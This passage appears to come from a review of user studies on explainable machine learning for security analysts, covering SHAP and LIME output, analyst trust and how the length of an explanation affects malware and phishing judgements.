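| Most important features | 3 | 15 | 7 |
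| Confidence in the verdict | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Similar examples | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| Relevant history of the file or address | 4 | 16 | 2 |

Only three of the 18 had seen highlighted features in a real tool, so most were judging the idea without having used it. The example was also easier to understand than much real output. It attributed a "malicious" verdict to a file's requests to known command servers, which attackers use to control infected machines. An analyst can act on that immediately, but a detector with EMBER features might highlight an unnamed import column. So approval of the example doesn't show that people would welcome a typical SHAP list.

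Ten participants wanted explanations to help them judge whether a model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Confidence scores help analysts set rules, such as checking by hand any verdict scored below 70%, but no participant said they would help explain an attack. Similar examples can help with that, because analysts may remember what the attacker did last time and what stopped it. Some participants worried about information overload, and that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Most also saw poor effectiveness, especially false alarms, as a key obstacle to adopting a tool, and explanations alone would not remove it.

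Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed actual SHAP and LIME output to ten people at one security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's systems. The alert concerned a network scan, in which an attacker probes a computer for openings. For comparison, the participants also saw an alert from a written rule, which fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The neural network's alert came with the top three features from SHAP or LIME. These were SHAP's:

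| Feature | Value | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | no next header for IPv6 | 0.18 |
| Time to live of the sender's packets | 254 | 0.14 |
| Sender's TCP window | 0 | 0.09 |

The heading of the importance column gives a sum of 8.2. If that is the total for all features, the three rows cover only 5% of it.

One participant said that SHAP and LIME saved time by pointing to values they would never have thought of checking, but the group as a whole saw no time advantage for either type of alert. An unexpected feature can also be a shortcut. A packet's time to live depends on the sender's settings and distance, so the value 254 might reflect the test network where the training data was recorded. We can't tell from the participants' reactions whether flagging that value was a real insight.

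Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide as much of the model as possible from analysts, but they reconsidered because many participants wanted to understand it better than SHAP and LIME allowed. Participants also asked for context that more attributions would not supply, such as which traffic was internal, how earlier alerts of the same type had turned out, and how well the model had performed in the past.

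*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 248 survey responses and interviews with 24 analysts. Nine of the analysts sorted incoming alerts, 11 investigated incidents and four hunted for hidden threats or held senior roles. Differences between these groups help to explain why some analysts want more detail than others. Those who sorted alerts wanted a short summary, known signs of attack and a recommended action. Investigators wanted an account that linked several alerts, while the most senior group wanted to see the model's workings and its uncertainty. Participants rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts during live work.

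Rastogi and colleagues summarise the interviews in a curve that shows trust rising and then falling as explanations become more complex. The curve is a conceptual drawing based on trust scores that the researchers assigned to interview statements and averaged for each level of detail. One analyst, for example, said they would trust a system that summarised a threat quickly. The researchers coded this as high trust at moderate detail and low trust at extreme detail, although the quoted remark doesn't mention extreme detail. The falling part of the curve therefore depends partly on the researchers' interpretation, and the curve doesn't show the number of features at which trust is highest.

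The participants were also willing to accept less accurate predictions if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Since false alarms can come with convincing explanations, more appealing explanations could increase over-reliance.

Singh and Mulgund (2025) conclude in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that explanations shift mental effort rather than remove it, because people move their attention from the original warning sign to the explanation. They also found that the prospect of scrutiny influences when professionals overrule the AI. A responder may therefore value an explanation as a record that justifies a decision, even if the explanation didn't change it.

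### People and models use different evidence

An explanation can be accurate and still point to things an analyst would never check. For *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues built an online game to find out what evidence people choose. Their 110 players, 72 novices and 38 experts, had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs as malicious or benign. Each round began with an empty report and 20 potential points. Players could add up to 15 sections, such as the imports, the strings or the network activity, and each section that contained data reduced the potential score by one point. A correct answer earned the remaining points, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

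Novices and experts chose roughly the same sections. They preferred dynamic evidence, meaning what a program did when it ran in a sandbox, to static properties of the file. Experts looked at many more sections when the program was benign, because they wanted to rule out every sign of bad intent. This supports the earlier suggestion that a very short list works poorly for benign verdicts. Players were probably more selective than they would be at work, because each section had a cost.

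The researchers then trained two models on 21,944 reports, half of them on malware. With every section available, both models performed about as well as an average expert. But they often relied on static properties. The resource section, which holds items such as icons and menus, ranked as the most useful for the models, while people ranked it last and almost never opened it.

An accurate SHAP list for these models would therefore highlight evidence that analysts normally ignore. An analyst could respond by learning to check the resource section, distrusting the model or ignoring the explanation. Shortening the list from 50 entries to five would not solve this problem.

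One possible solution is to train the detector only on evidence that people use. When Aonzo and colleagues gave the models only the sections that experts had chosen for each program, the models did worse than random guessing, but a detector trained on such sections might still work. If the models were trained on complete reports, removing most sections afterwards would give them inputs unlike their training data. A fairer test would train new models on the sections that analysts prefer and compare them with models trained on complete reports.

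### Short and long explanations

None of these studies gave malware analysts both a short and a full explanation of the same verdicts, so they don't show how shortening an explanation would affect an analyst's speed, trust or accuracy. A few comparisons come closer, but each differs from that test in an important way.

Rastogi and colleagues give figures for analysts who sorted ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. With the adapted version, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. But they don't state how many analysts took part, and their methods section describes only the survey and interviews. The adapted explanations differed in content as well as in amount of detail, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of length.

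*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the style of an explanation affected how accurately analysts made decisions, their workload and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. It recommends including evidence against the verdict, such as a note that a threat is 80% likely but that the system has detected no earlier movement through the network. A list of only the features that point towards malware would omit such evidence, regardless of its length.

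A laboratory study with 36 ordinary computer users suggests that a few readable facts can help people recognize malware. In *I'm regretting that I hit run* (2025), participants decided whether to install real programs, some of them malicious, on a Windows laptop. In a second session, they also had a tool that showed each program's processor use, the files it accessed and the countries it contacted. Participants were already surprisingly accurate in the first session, and they improved in the second. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the tool always came in the second session. The tool also displayed facts about the program instead of explaining a model's verdict. Malware writers can avoid some of the signs that participants relied on.

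The clearest comparison of short and long explanations comes from phishing, in which attackers use deceptive links to steal information. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021), in *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, asked 153 people online to judge whether links were safe. People with a full report on a link were right 93% of the time, compared with 83% for those with a summary and 65% for those who saw only the link with its domain highlighted. People with the summary therefore made more than twice as many mistakes as those with the full report.

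This result is a reason not to assume that shorter explanations are better, but it may not apply to SHAP lists. The researchers designed the report so that ordinary people could understand the features of a link, so an extra line can give the reader a new and usable fact. The eleventh feature in a SHAP list may be another sign of packing or an unnamed column, and reading it could take time without helping the analyst decide.
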